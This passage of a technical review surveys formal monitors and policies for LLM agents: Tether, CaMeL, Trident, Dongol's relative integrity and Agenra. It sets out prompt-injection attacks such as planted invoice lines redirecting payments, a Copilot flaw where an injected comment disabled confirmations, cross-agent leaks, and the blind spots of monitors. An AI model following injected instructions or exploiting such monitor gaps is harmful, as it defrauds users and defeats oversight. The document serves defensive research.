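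The researchers also instructed a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to act as an attacker and try to get past the monitor. It had up to 15 rounds for each of ten tasks in a small invented environment. Five tasks were to send out a protected file, and five were to alter a protected location. A second model discarded any action outside Tether's scope before it reached the monitor. Fuzzing and these attacks revealed gaps in Isolate. The researchers fixed the gaps, and the attacker's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions.

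That is good progress, and each gap had a definite cause that the researchers could remove permanently. But the Lean proofs could not have revealed any of these gaps, because the gaps lay outside what the proofs describe. The tests also used only ten tasks and one attacking model.

### 344 attacks out of 344

For the main evaluation, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks step by step inside Tether. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, with 88 ordinary tasks and four harmful side tasks. LinuxArena covers software engineering in ten simulated production environments, with more than 340 ordinary tasks and 81 harmful ones. In some runs the agent did only the ordinary task, and in others it also pursued a harmful one.

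The researchers compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews proposed commands. Auto Mode used Claude Sonnet 5 and ran once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy and labels written into its instructions.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena | Harmless runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmless runs blocked, LinuxArena |
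|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 145 of 145 | 5 of 218 | 69 of 1,372 |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 173 of 199 | 142 of 145 | 77 of 218 | 78 of 1,372 |
| Auto Mode, Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 143 of 145 | 32 of 218 | 23 of 1,372 |

Observing effects had a clear advantage in this comparison. Tether, which does this, blocked all 344 attacks, while Auto Mode missed 29 with its default rules and 37 with Tether's policy. With either set of rules, Auto Mode did not catch attacks hidden inside scripts, where the command line doesn't reveal what the script will do. It could also reach different verdicts on the same run.

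The result is less one-sided on harmless runs, where Tether wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) and Auto Mode with Tether's policy blocked 55. In 50 of Tether's 74 cases the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, and in seven it had contacted a server that the task didn't mention. Tether was applying the policy as written in those 57 cases, and a user might be glad of some of the refusals. The other 17, about 1% of the harmless runs, came from the limits of system calls. A command that searches every file on the machine opens the secret ones too, and Tether has to treat the agent as having read them.

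When attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber stopped attacks even if the false alarm rate is low. If one run in a thousand were an attack, Tether at these rates would block about 46 harmless runs for every attack it stopped.

There are two reasons to expect somewhat worse results elsewhere. First, the agents in the recordings were not trying to get past Tether. Second, the researchers used the benchmarks to develop the policy. A language model proposed rules, the researchers tried them on benchmark runs, and they repeated this until the policy had its seven properties without blocking too much. They sensibly set the labels for each task from its ordinary description, without using the harmful side task, but the shared rules have not been tested on a collection of tasks that played no part in shaping them.

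Auto Mode was the only competitor tested. Sistla and colleagues could not run Amazon's formal policy engine, Dogwood, and its sandbox, Strands Box, on these benchmarks because those tools use a restricted shell and don't support arbitrary Linux programs.

### What "in scope" left out

The 344 attacks are those in scope. The researchers first dropped runs that depended on outside services they couldn't imitate or that they couldn't replay to the end. From the rest, they kept only runs in which every action took place in the foreground, Isolate could capture it, and Tether had a model of its meaning. This left 417 runs from MonitoringBenchHonest and 1,517 from LinuxArena.

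The replayable runs outside that scope are mainly of two kinds. The first kind requires a judgement about content. For example, an agent allowed to edit a program may put something malicious into it without breaking any rule about files, networks or privileges. Sistla and colleagues put runs of this kind at 28.2% for MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% for LinuxArena, and say that no formal monitor can handle them.

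The others involve outside state that Tether doesn't trace, such as databases and processes that keep running in the background. These account for another 36.3% and 71.5%. Tether can detect that an agent is using a database, for instance, but can't follow what happens to the data inside it. With a stricter policy, it can block every such use or ask the user. That protects against attacks through these routes, but it also stops harmless database queries, which the 4.7% doesn't include.

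Sistla and colleagues give only percentages for the excluded runs, and it's unclear whether these are percentages of all the replayable runs or only of the excluded ones. Readers therefore can't calculate how many attacks the evaluation left out, or what share of all attacks Tether would have stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that 28% of attacks were of the kind that requires a judgement about content. A monitor that blocked all the others would then stop 72%.

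The 100% result is conditional, because the researchers selected runs in which Tether could capture and interpret every action, which is nearly the premise in question. Their evaluation is good evidence that Tether blocks attacks when the premise holds, but it doesn't show how often that is. The percentages for the excluded runs are more informative about that, and they suggest that agents in realistic server environments often act through things Tether doesn't model. The comparison with Auto Mode has the same restriction, since it excludes attacks that depend on content, which a language model might handle better than a formal monitor.

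Tether can't interpret a few kernel facilities that move data without the usual read and write calls, so it sensibly denies programs access to them. This blocks operations it might otherwise fail to translate, but somewhat limits what the agent can do. Encrypted web traffic is a more practical obstacle. In the experiments, Tether could read the contents of encrypted requests only when they went to services that the researchers had imitated, so general use would need another component to decrypt the rest.

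### How other researchers state the premise

David and colleagues separate what they prove from what a deployment must ensure. They describe the requirements of their Effect Observability Assumption (timely and correct events, and correct declarations about disclosure) as "deployment obligations, not mechanized lemmas". Their Lean files include a simple deployment model in which mediation is a true-or-false flag. Lean verifies what follows when the flag is true, but engineers must establish whether it is true of a real system.

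They built no monitor, so they have no evidence of their own on this. Attempts to act from inside the sandbox could support the claim that events arrive in time, and a method like Tether's fuzzing could support the claim that they are correct. The declarations about disclosure are harder to test, because a message with the wrong declaration looks like one with the right declaration until someone reads it.

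Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, build the assumption into the proof. Their agent has to submit each action in a fixed format, and ordinary software turns it into a logical formula. An automated solver then checks whether

s ∧ ⟦j⟧ ∧ Φ

can be true, where s describes the current state, ⟦j⟧ is the formula for the action and Φ stands for the safety rules. If the three contradict each other, the action doesn't run.

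In the banking example, the daily limit is 500, and the state records how much money has gone out. If the agent transfers 300 and then asks to transfer another 300, the system blocks the second transfer because it would bring the total to 600, even though each transfer is below the limit.

The proof shows by induction that every state the system reaches obeys the rules. It depends on each action the solver allows doing exactly what the formula describes, and Wu and colleagues assume this by ruling out any "unmodeled side-effects". Suppose the bank charges a fee of 5 per transfer and the formula omits it. The solver then allows transfers of 300 and 200. The system records a total of 500, but 510 has left the account.

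In Wu and colleagues' tests of the banking example, the system blocked every attack and no legitimate sequence for five language models, while a sixth produced no valid runs. Each check took the solver 0.44 milliseconds on average. Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations of the mechanism. Because they designed both the environment and the formulas, the tests provide little evidence about whether formulas match the behaviour of a real bank. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that formulas and actual behaviour may diverge in more open settings.

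Better evidence would come from carrying out each kind of action on the real system and comparing every resulting change with what the formula predicts. This should be feasible when there are only a few kinds of action. Wu and colleagues keep the number small so that people can check each translation by hand.

The most detailed statement is in *Trident* (2026), which divides an agent among three language models. One makes plans but never reads untrusted text, one reads untrusted text but has no permissions, and one writes the task's policy from trusted information alone. A monitor checks everything they produce. The theorems limit how much untrusted text can influence the agent's plan, and they rest on five conditions:

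| Condition | What has to be true | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| C1, mediation and isolation | Every tool call passes through the monitor, its arguments stay fixed between the check and the execution, and each model receives only the text meant for it | A review of the sandbox, and attempts to act from inside it |
| C2, declared dependencies | Each tool correctly lists everything it may read, select or change | A comparison of the list with the tool's code and with traces of real runs |
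| C3, storage and structure | Whatever derives from untrusted data also counts as untrusted | Proofs about the code that handles labels |
| C4, policy and approval | The administrator's policy stays fixed during the task, the solver is never wrong when it finds no violation, and the user and the approval screen are trustworthy | Access controls, independent checks of the solver's answers, and studies of how people approve requests |
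| C5, logical execution | Actions happen one at a time, and every permitted tool call succeeds | A queue for tool calls, and records of how often they fail |

Trident's designers have provided some of this evidence. Besides checking the theorems in Lean, they used Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, on selected parts of the running monitor, including the code that enforces policies and the code that passes labels on. This supports C3 in particular, and it is better evidence about the running software than a proof about a model alone.

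C2 looks like the weakest of the five. If untrusted text determines the amount of a payment, the account balance also depends on that text. Trident marks the balance as untrusted only if the payment tool has declared that it changes the balance. Otherwise, the monitor continues to treat the balance as trusted. Trident treats unknown dependencies as untrusted, but it doesn't recognize a dependency as unknown when the tool leaves it off its list of effects. Descriptions disagree with the code for about one MCP tool in ten, so it would be unwise to accept these lists without checking them.

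C5 will often be false in ordinary use, because servers time out, sometimes after carrying out the request. The monitor's count of the agent's payments may then be wrong. Trident's experiments can't show how often this happens, or how often C2 fails, because they use simulated tools from the AgentDojo benchmark.

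## Harm done through permitted actions

Even if nothing bypasses the mediator, every tool does exactly what it declares, and the mediator interprets every effect correctly, the agent can still do harm with actions the policy permits. It can pay the wrong supplier, tell a customer something false, or do two harmless things in an order that makes them harmful. A better policy would prevent some of these harms, but others depend on facts that no mediator can observe.

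### What a monitor can enforce

A mediator watches a single run and has to decide on each step before it happens. It can't see what the agent will do later, or what the agent would have done if a file had contained something else. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what this means for any mechanism that observes a program's steps and stops the program just before it would break the policy. Such a mechanism can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

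- It judges each run on its own, so a system complies if every one of its runs does.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right. (The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation in the hope of a later repair.)
- Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three are safety properties. Each requires that some bad thing never happen, and any violation happens at an identifiable step. Formally, if Γ is the set of acceptable runs and σ is a run outside it, there is a number i such that no continuation of the first i steps of σ belongs to Γ.

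Schneider's example is a policy that forbids a program from sending a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves the monitor to the second state, where it blocks any attempt to send. The limits on folders, tools and steps in the PocketFlow proof are safety properties too.

A promise that every request will eventually get an answer is not a safety property. The answer may still come however long the user has waited, so no finite part of a run breaks the promise. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, but a monitor that can only stop the program still can't enforce it, because stopping the program doesn't keep the deadline from passing. Monitors that can also insert actions can enforce somewhat more.

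Some policies can't be checked by looking at a single run. Suppose an agent with access to medical records sends an outsider the word "yes". The same run reveals nothing if the agent would have sent "yes" about any patient, but leaks information if it would have sent "no" about a healthy one.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of such policies. If T is the set of all runs a system can produce, an ordinary property is a set P of runs, and the system satisfies it if T ⊆ P, so each run can be judged separately. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of runs, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H, so satisfaction may depend on how the runs compare. The standard example is noninterference, which requires that changing the secret inputs changes nothing an unauthorised observer can see. A limit on the average response time over all runs is another, because one slow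 run is acceptable if the others are fast enough. The Reasoning Integrity theorem of Jiang and colleagues, which compares two runs with different hidden memories, also states a hyperproperty.

A refinement proof shows that a program keeps the ordinary properties of its specification, but not necessarily the hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a specification that allows a system to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the specification satisfies noninterference. A program that always outputs the secret bit does only what the specification allows, so it can have a correct refinement proof, but it violates noninterference because it reveals the secret. Refinement does preserve safety hyperproperties.

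In practice, a monitor prevents leaks by enforcing a safety property that is stricter than necessary. For example, it can block every message after a file read. No message can then reveal a file's contents, but an agent that has read a harmless file, such as a canteen menu, can't answer an email. Tether's labels make a finer-grained version of the same tradeoff, which is one reason it blocks some harmless runs.

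### True and false messages look the same

Suppose an agent is allowed to answer customers' emails and tells one customer that her parcel left the warehouse this morning. The message may be true, or the driver may have forgotten the parcel without anything in the company's computers showing it. The agent's request, the event and the mediator's state before and after are identical in both cases, so the predicate Π(s, a, e, s′) has the same value, and the policy must permit both messages or refuse both. A hyperproperty would not help, because the two cases differ only in facts outside the runs.

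The company could add the warehouse's records to the mediator's state and permit the message only if the records show that the parcel has left. This is worth doing for messages in a fixed form, but it guarantees only that the message agrees with the records. Free text can also mislead even when every statement in it is true.

Deception is harder still, because it depends on what the sender believes, which a tool call doesn't reveal. Good judgement is similarly hard to enforce. A policy can limit refunds to £40, but whether a particular customer should get £40 depends on whether her story is true and on how she and others will behave afterwards.

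Moon and Varshney leave such properties to other methods and argue that the worst failures are of another kind, because stolen data, irreversible payments, deleted databases and sabotaged monitoring all require the agent to cross a boundary where a mediator can stop it. These failures do happen at the boundary, but a payment to the wrong supplier crosses it as a permitted payment, and the mediator can stop that payment only if a rule distinguishes it from a payment to the right supplier. An agent with no access to a database can also write a convincing false message to an employee who has access. Sistla and colleagues excluded some runs from Tether's evaluation because they required a judgement about content, and those runs belong in this category too.

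### Borrowed authority

Permitted actions can also go wrong because the agent acts on behalf of more than one party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its compiler could write debugging output to any file the user named. The company had also given the compiler permission to write to the compiler's own directory, so that it could collect statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

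Every check worked as designed. The compiler had some authority from the user and some from the company, and it couldn't indicate which it was using. Tymshare added a way to choose between the two, but soon found programs that needed more than two sources of authority.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. To get debugging output, a user gives the compiler a capability for the destination file. Users without access to the billing file have no capability for it to give.

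An agent is a deputy in the same position, because it acts with its user's access to a mailbox and a bank account while reading text from people who have access to neither. If a stranger persuades it by email to forward a contract, the mail server permits this because the user is allowed to forward contracts. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) gave the first formal definition of freedom from such attacks in a programming-language setting and related it to information-flow integrity, which limits how far untrusted data can influence trusted results.

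Capabilities alone help an agent less than they helped the compiler. A programmer can give separate capabilities to the part of a compiler that writes statistics and the part that writes debugging output. A language model that holds capabilities for both the mailbox and the bank account chooses which to use based on everything it has read, including the stranger's email.

### Harmless steps in a harmful order

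A mediator that checks each call in isolation may also permit every step of a harmful sequence. When the harm comes from the combined amount, as with the two transfers in Wu and colleagues' banking example, the mediator only needs to keep a running total. A limit on that total is still a safety property, because any violation happens at a specific payment, the one that exceeds the limit.

In other combinations, one permitted action removes the check on later ones. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a 2025 flaw in the agent mode of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Copilot asked the user before it ran a terminal command, but not before it wrote to a file in the project folder. One of those files contained a setting that switched the confirmations off. A planted comment could therefore lead the agent to change the setting and then run commands without confirmation.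 Each step complied with the rules in force at that moment. The editor, VS Code, now asks the user before the agent changes these settings.

A monitor that recorded past actions could have enforced a rule against this sequence, but someone would have had to anticipate the sequence first, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length.

### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

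Dongol's paper offers a way to judge an agent without listing the bad sequences. Traditional integrity requires that untrusted data not influence trusted results. A useful agent can't meet this requirement, because to pay an invoice, for example, it has to take the amount from an outside document. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan, fixed before either reads any untrusted text, and acts under the same monitor. The reference agent reads untrusted text only as data, while the real agent may obey instructions in it whenever that suits the attacker.

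For a run τ, let T(τ) be the list of its trusted inputs, such as the task and anything the agent reads from a trusted source. Let TE(τ) be the list of those inputs together with the agent's effects, in the order in which they occur. The agent has relative integrity if the following holds for any two of its runs τ₁ and τ₂:

If T(τ₁) = T(τ₂) but TE(τ₁) ≠ TE(τ₂), then the reference agent has runs ρ₁ and ρ₂, starting from corresponding states, with TE(ρ₁) = TE(τ₁) and TE(ρ₂) = TE(τ₂).

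If two runs have the same trusted inputs but different effects, something untrusted caused the difference. The reference agent must then be able to produce each run's list of effects, though it may read different untrusted text to do so. The attacker can therefore make the agent do only what they could have made the reference agent do by writing some other document.

In the main example, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. There are four possible invoices, and the agent obeys each of them:

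| The invoice | What the agent does | Can the reference agent do this? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an ordinary invoice from Bob | Pays Bob | Yes, from the same invoice | Accept |
| Adds an instruction to change the payee to Mallory | Pays Mallory | Yes, from an invoice with Mallory in the payee field | Accept |
| Adds an instruction to pay Mallory £1,000 as well | Makes two payments | No, the plan contains only one payment | Reject |
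| Adds an instruction to delete Bob's email afterwards | Pays Bob and deletes the email | No, the plan deletes nothing | Reject |

The two rejections have short proofs. Before the payment step, the reference agent can make one more payment, and after it none, so none of its runs contains two payments. It can never delete anything.

The definition compares whole lists rather than just sets of effects because an attacker may gain from changing the order. Suppose the user sends "cancel" and an injected instruction delays the payment until after that message. The inputs and effects are the same as in a run where the payment came first, but a reference agent that respects the cancellation can't produce them in this order, so the property rejects the run.

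### Whether it is right to accept the changed payee

Dongol accepts the second invoice because obeying it gives the attacker nothing new. An attacker who can write the invoice could have named Mallory as the payee, and even the reference agent would have paid her. The weakness is in the plan, which pays whomever an invoice names.

This seems to answer correctly whether obeying injected text gave the attacker more power, but it rests on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker controls the whole invoice. If the payee comes from the company's own supplier records and the attacker can write only in a comment field, the payee is a trusted input. The reference agent then always pays Bob, so changing the payee violates the property. Anyone who applies the property therefore has to decide carefully which data to trust.

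The other assumption in the model is that only the agent looks at the invoice. If a clerk glanced at invoices before the agent paid them, the clerk might stop one made out openly to Mallory but miss a hidden instruction in one made out to Bob. The agent's obedience to that instruction would then help the attacker.

The name "integrity" could also mislead a buyer, because an agent with this property may still pay the wrong person. The company therefore needs a further rule, such as paying only known suppliers. Dongol shows that the company can check such a rule on the reference agent alone. If the real agent has relative integrity and every run of the reference agent obeys the rule, then the rule also holds for every run of the real agent in which the attacker can change the effects.

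A buggy agent can also have relative integrity. For example, an agent that pays both Bob and Mallory whatever the invoice contains has the property, because the attacker's text does not change what it does.

Relative integrity is a hyperproperty, meaning that it depends on the agent's whole set of possible runs, so a mediator can't test for it by observing one run. But removing possible runs never destroys the property, so a sufficiently strict safety policy can establish it. Dongol proves this for a policy called a "fence". When the agent first reads untrusted text, the fence withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The theorem holds for any plan and any model in his basic setting, provided no later trusted input restores those tools. The fence also prevents the agent from paying a legitimate bill after reading it. A list of permitted payees is far less disruptive and stops payments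 to strangers, but it doesn't stop a second payment to a supplier on the list.

### One email that works for every customer

Relative integrity is about what an attacker can cause, while relative security is about what an attacker can learn. Relative security requires that every leak of the real agent also be a leak of the reference agent. An agent can satisfy either property without the other. For example, an assistant might send its user's calendar to everyone who writes to it. If an injection makes it send the calendar twice, the second copy reveals nothing new, so relative security holds, but the extra message violates relative integrity.

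An agent can also pass both tests and still be vulnerable, because the two tests may rely on different runs of the reference agent. Relative robustness rules this out by requiring relative integrity and also that, for every leak, the same runs of the reference agent reproduce both the leak and the effects.

Dongol's example is a support desk that must check a customer's identity before it discusses an order. The plan reads the customer's credential (such as a name and postcode) and the order details, and then an incoming email. It shows the email and the credential to a model that has no tools and asks whether the email contains the credential. If the model answers yes, the desk replies with the order details. An attacker who doesn't know the credential can therefore get the order details by writing an email that persuades the model to answer yes.

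The desk satisfies relative security because the reference agent already lets anyone test a guess by sending it in and seeing whether the desk refuses. It satisfies relative integrity because a genuine customer who quotes the credential gets the same reply. It fails only relative robustness, because the attacker's email works for every customer and no single email does that to the reference agent. A genuine email contains one customer's credential and obtains one customer's order. Dongol proves that the desk has relative robustness exactly when the model accepts no email for two different valid credentials.

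Every action in this attack was permitted, because sending order details to customers who have passed the check is the desk's job. The remedy is for the model to extract the credential from the email and for ordinary code to compare it with the correct one.

Recorded attempts from the game Tensor Trust show that this can happen with real models. Players protected accounts with prompts that contained a secret code. Dongol placed an invented secret record behind 43 of the accounts and replayed the answers the model had given. One 18-character input, which contained none of the codes, obtained all 43 records, although the accounts used 36 different codes. He chose these accounts because the input worked on them. It had failed on 34 other working defences, so the result proves that such inputs exist but doesn't measure how common they are today.

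Relative robustness is sometimes too strict. It rejects an agent even when an attacker could learn the same secret and cause the same message through the reference agent, but only in separate runs. An agent whose behaviour varies at random can also fail relative integrity, even without an attacker. The proofs have been checked in Isabelle, but they concern simplified models of the products and don't cover timing.

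### CaMeL fixes the plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is a working system built around a fixed plan. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A privileged model turns the user's request into a plan and never sees untrusted data. A quarantined model processes that data but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

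The plan is a Python program. If the user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to be sent to Dana, it might look like this:

```
notes = read_file("meeting-notes")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise", notes)
send_email("dana@example.com", summary)
```

The program sends one email, to Dana, whatever the notes contain. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. If a program has branches, untrusted data can influence which one it takes, but can't add a new one. The attacker may still determine the summary's content, so CaMeL also has policies on arguments. For instance, a policy can block an email that draws on private data if the recipient isn't allowed to read that data.

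The guarantee applies to one agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it can be lost when agents pass work to each other. In their experiment, a coordinating agent obtained a list of job applicants from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. All three agents used CaMeL without extra policies. The coordinator inserted the summary into its instruction, and the notification agent treated the whole instruction as coming from its user. It therefore obeyed a line that the researchers had planted in the database, and also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. As in Hardy's problem, the notification agent could not tell which words carried the user's authority.

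The remedy sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On a benchmark with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent individually, and 0.0% with the separate channels. Protecting each agent individually was effective against these attacks, but it didn't provide the guarantee one might have expected.

CaMeL has no soundness theorem. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found mistakes in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks data, some of which can leak information through side channels. They also used Lean to build Randori, an alternative agent whose interpreter has machine-checked noninterference theorems.

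### How many tasks CaMeL completes

The published results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with planted attacks, depend heavily on the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces them for two models that newer ones have since replaced:

| Model | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (high) | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 of 963 |
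| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 of 963 |

Other researchers obtained lower completion rates. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, and none of 629 attacks succeeded.

To isolate the effect of the policies, Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with and without them, three times per task in each condition. Without policies, it completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 of 48 with MiMo-v2.5. With policies, it completed 18 of 48 with each model, because many of the tasks require flows that the policies forbid.

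The policies added little security in this test. Attacks succeeded in 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished without the policies, and in none of the 588 that finished with them. But this probably understates their value. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a step that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so keeping the plan fixed is normally enough to stop it. An attacker who knew the plan would instead target the data it handles, and only the policies protect against that.

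The policies still allow harm when a user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and an attacker has replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. The plan and the tool are both correct, and the user did ask the agent to do what the file says. Dongol's reference agent would make the same payment, so the payment also satisfies relative integrity.

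With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies, partly because its plans can declare in advance that they will treat certain untrusted data as trusted. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, both times through a replaced payment file. Without such declarations, Randori blocks this attack, but it also can't make legitimate payments from files, and two of the models completed five or six fewer runs out of 48. Garby and colleagues conclude that these cases are a limit of all defences that track where information comes from, since CaMeL and other systems have the same problem.

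### What narrower permissions cost

The obvious response is to permit fewer actions. If the agent can pay only three suppliers, it can't pay Mallory, however persuasive her invoice is. *Trident* develops this idea for tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads. In its example, a manager has forwarded a caterer's email, and the user asks the agent to "take care of what it asks for" and pay from the team account. A planted line in the email gives new bank details.

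The company's general policy allows payments of up to $5,000 to three suppliers on file. For this task, Trident permits a single payment, and the account number must come from the supplier's record, not from the email. The email can still influence which supplier gets the money and how much. But the worst payment it can now cause is $5,000 to a genuine supplier who wasn't owed it, which the company has a fair chance of getting back. If the user had mentioned a maximum of $2,500, Trident could have lowered the limit to that. These restrictions also prevent the agent from paying a new caterer until an administrator adds it to the records.

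Trident limits the influence of untrusted text with two budgets. The planning model can't read the email, but it can send queries that have a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether the email contains an invoice. Each answer uses up part of an influence budget β, measured in bits, and signals such as a refused call use up a feedback budget σ. If the trusted inputs, the randomness and the user's decisions are held fixed, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) observable courses of action. For example, a budget of three yes-or-no answers and no feedback allows at most eight. The theorem doesn't limit how harmful each one is, so one of the eight could be the $5,000 payment. The budgets are therefore most useful with a narrow policy.

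Narrow permissions reduce an agent's usefulness less when it can still change its plan. In the SecureClaw comparison, Progent restricted individual tool calls without fixing the plan in advance, and the agent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, about twice as many as with CaMeL. However, at least 20 of the 629 attacks succeeded against Progent.

Fixing the plan in advance limits an agent most when it has to discover what to do as it works. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) tested CaMeL on recorded tasks for three agents from AgentDyn, a benchmark of less predictable work on GitHub, shopping and daily life. CaMeL completed none of the tasks, because its planner couldn't write a complete plan beforehand. A fixed plan may also prevent the agent from noticing a mistake. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) reports a failure in its own system in which a model picked the wrong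 address from some data, which the plan then used without checking it.

Trident's own benchmark has 45 tasks that require reading untrusted data. Under attack, Trident completed between 54% and 74% of them, depending on the model, so at least a quarter went unfinished. It still did better on average than CaMeL and the other defences tested, and no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the doubtful calls.

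A company that pays the same ten suppliers every month loses very little by restricting its agent to paying them. Restricting an agent that handles unfamiliar requests all day sacrifices more, since much of what makes it useful is also what an attacker would exploit. Trident's designers give as the extreme case requests such as "Do what Jane's email says", for which no policy can always distinguish what the user wants from what an attacker wants. Narrower permissions can only limit the damage from such requests.

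## The gap between the written policy and what people meant

A mediator enforces its policy whether or not the policy is a good one. Let A be the set of runs that the policy allows, and W the set of runs that the people in charge would accept. The specification gap is the difference between the two. Runs in A but not in W are harm that the mediator lets through, and runs in W but not in A are legitimate work that it blocks. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since no policy over actions can separate a true message from a false one that looks the same. The rest comes from how people write and maintain policies:

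- Nobody wrote a rule that the task needed.
- Somebody revised a policy that had been right.
- A formal rule doesn't mean the same as the ordinary sentence it came from.
- A rule is true whatever the agent does (it is vacuous), so it forbids nothing.

### A private report for Alice

In the main example of *Agenra*, a user wants the agent to send the public fields of a private report to Alice, once. The agent has six tools. `Read` fetches the report, and `Sanitize` copies out the fields that can be made public. `Lookup` gets Alice's record from a directory, and `Extract` takes her address from it. `Other` fetches unrelated outside content, and `Send` sends an email.

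The first policy had three main parts. An email could carry only data labeled Public, which included the output of `Sanitize` but not the report itself. The recipient had to be the address that the directory lookup returned. The agent could try to send only once, even if the mail server failed.

All three parts work, but together they still let the agent send Alice something other than the report. Content from `Other` is also labeled Public, which means only that it isn't secret. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent use its one permitted email to send Alice an attacker's text.

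Agenra's designers added a rule that the body of the email must be a result of `Sanitize`:

```
origin report_body { via: Send argument: body producer: Sanitize }
```

The mediator checks the body's source against its own record of which call produced it, so the same words from another tool don't qualify. None of the attacks in the designers' trials with real agents had exploited the gap. But when the designers replayed the calls from those trials, the first policy allowed five calls whose body came from the wrong source. The new rule rejects all five and permits all six orders in which an agent can legitimately carry out the steps.

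That closes the gap the designers had found but leaves another. The rule restricts where the body comes from but not what goes into `Sanitize`, so the agent can fetch the attacker's text, pass it through `Sanitize` and send the result. This also uses up the only permission to release the report, so the agent can't then send the real fields. A further rule of the same form, which requires the input of `Sanitize` to come from `Read`, blocks this and again keeps all six orders. So the policy for a task that fits in one sentence needed two corrections, even though people who design policy languages had written it.

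*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes similar omissions with its monitor, FORGE. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the largest file, and a rule permits the deletion of whichever file a listing shows as the largest. Once the agent has deleted that file and listed the folder again, the rule permits it to delete the next largest file too, though the user asked for only one deletion. Palumbo and colleagues added a rule that refuses a deletion if any listing the agent has seen shows a different file as the largest.

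Another omission remained in the policy they tested on AgentDojo. A user asked for a hotel below a maximum price for certain dates, and an injected instruction told the agent to book the most expensive hotel for those dates. The policy allowed the booking because the hotel was in the trusted catalogue and there was no rule about price. This happened in only 3 of 4,745 attacked runs, but that count depends on how often the benchmark tests the omission and doesn't measure how serious it is.

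### A wider permission that blocks legitimate work

Companies routinely revise their agents' permissions. The app builder Dyad, for example, raised its agent's free-message quota from five to ten. A revision that only adds permissions can still break something that used to work, and *Agenra* gives a small example.

An agent may delete A once and B once. The policy lists two permissions, and the mediator charges each request to the first one that covers it and isn't used up:

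1. One deletion of B.
2. One deletion of A.

Somebody then widens permission 1 so that it covers one deletion of either A or B.

| What the agent does | Original policy | Widened policy |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes A, then B | A uses permission 2 and B uses permission 1, so both succeed | A uses permission 1 and nothing is left for B, so the mediator refuses B |
| Deletes B, then A | Both succeed | B uses permission 1 and A uses permission 2, so both succeed |
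| Deletes A, then A again | The mediator refuses the second deletion | The first uses permission 1 and the second uses permission 2, so both succeed |

The wider permission blocks a legitimate task and allows a forbidden one. Two natural tests pass despite both problems. One checks that each individual deletion the old policy allowed is still allowed at the start of a task, and the other is a trial run that deletes B first.

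No method of choosing permissions, however clever, always works. Suppose one permission covers a single deletion of A or B, and another covers a single deletion of A or C. If the agent deletes A first, the mediator has to count that deletion against one of the permissions. Using the first leaves no permission to delete B, using the second leaves none to delete C, and the mediator can't determine in advance which the agent will need. Adam Barth and John Mitchell published this argument about digital media licences in 2006.

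*Agenra* therefore treats the preservation of workflows as a property of its own. Write Adm(P) for all the sequences of calls, with their results, that policy P admits. A revision from P to P′ preserves workflows if

Adm(P) ⊆ Adm(P′)

Safety is the separate requirement that Adm(P′) contain nothing forbidden.

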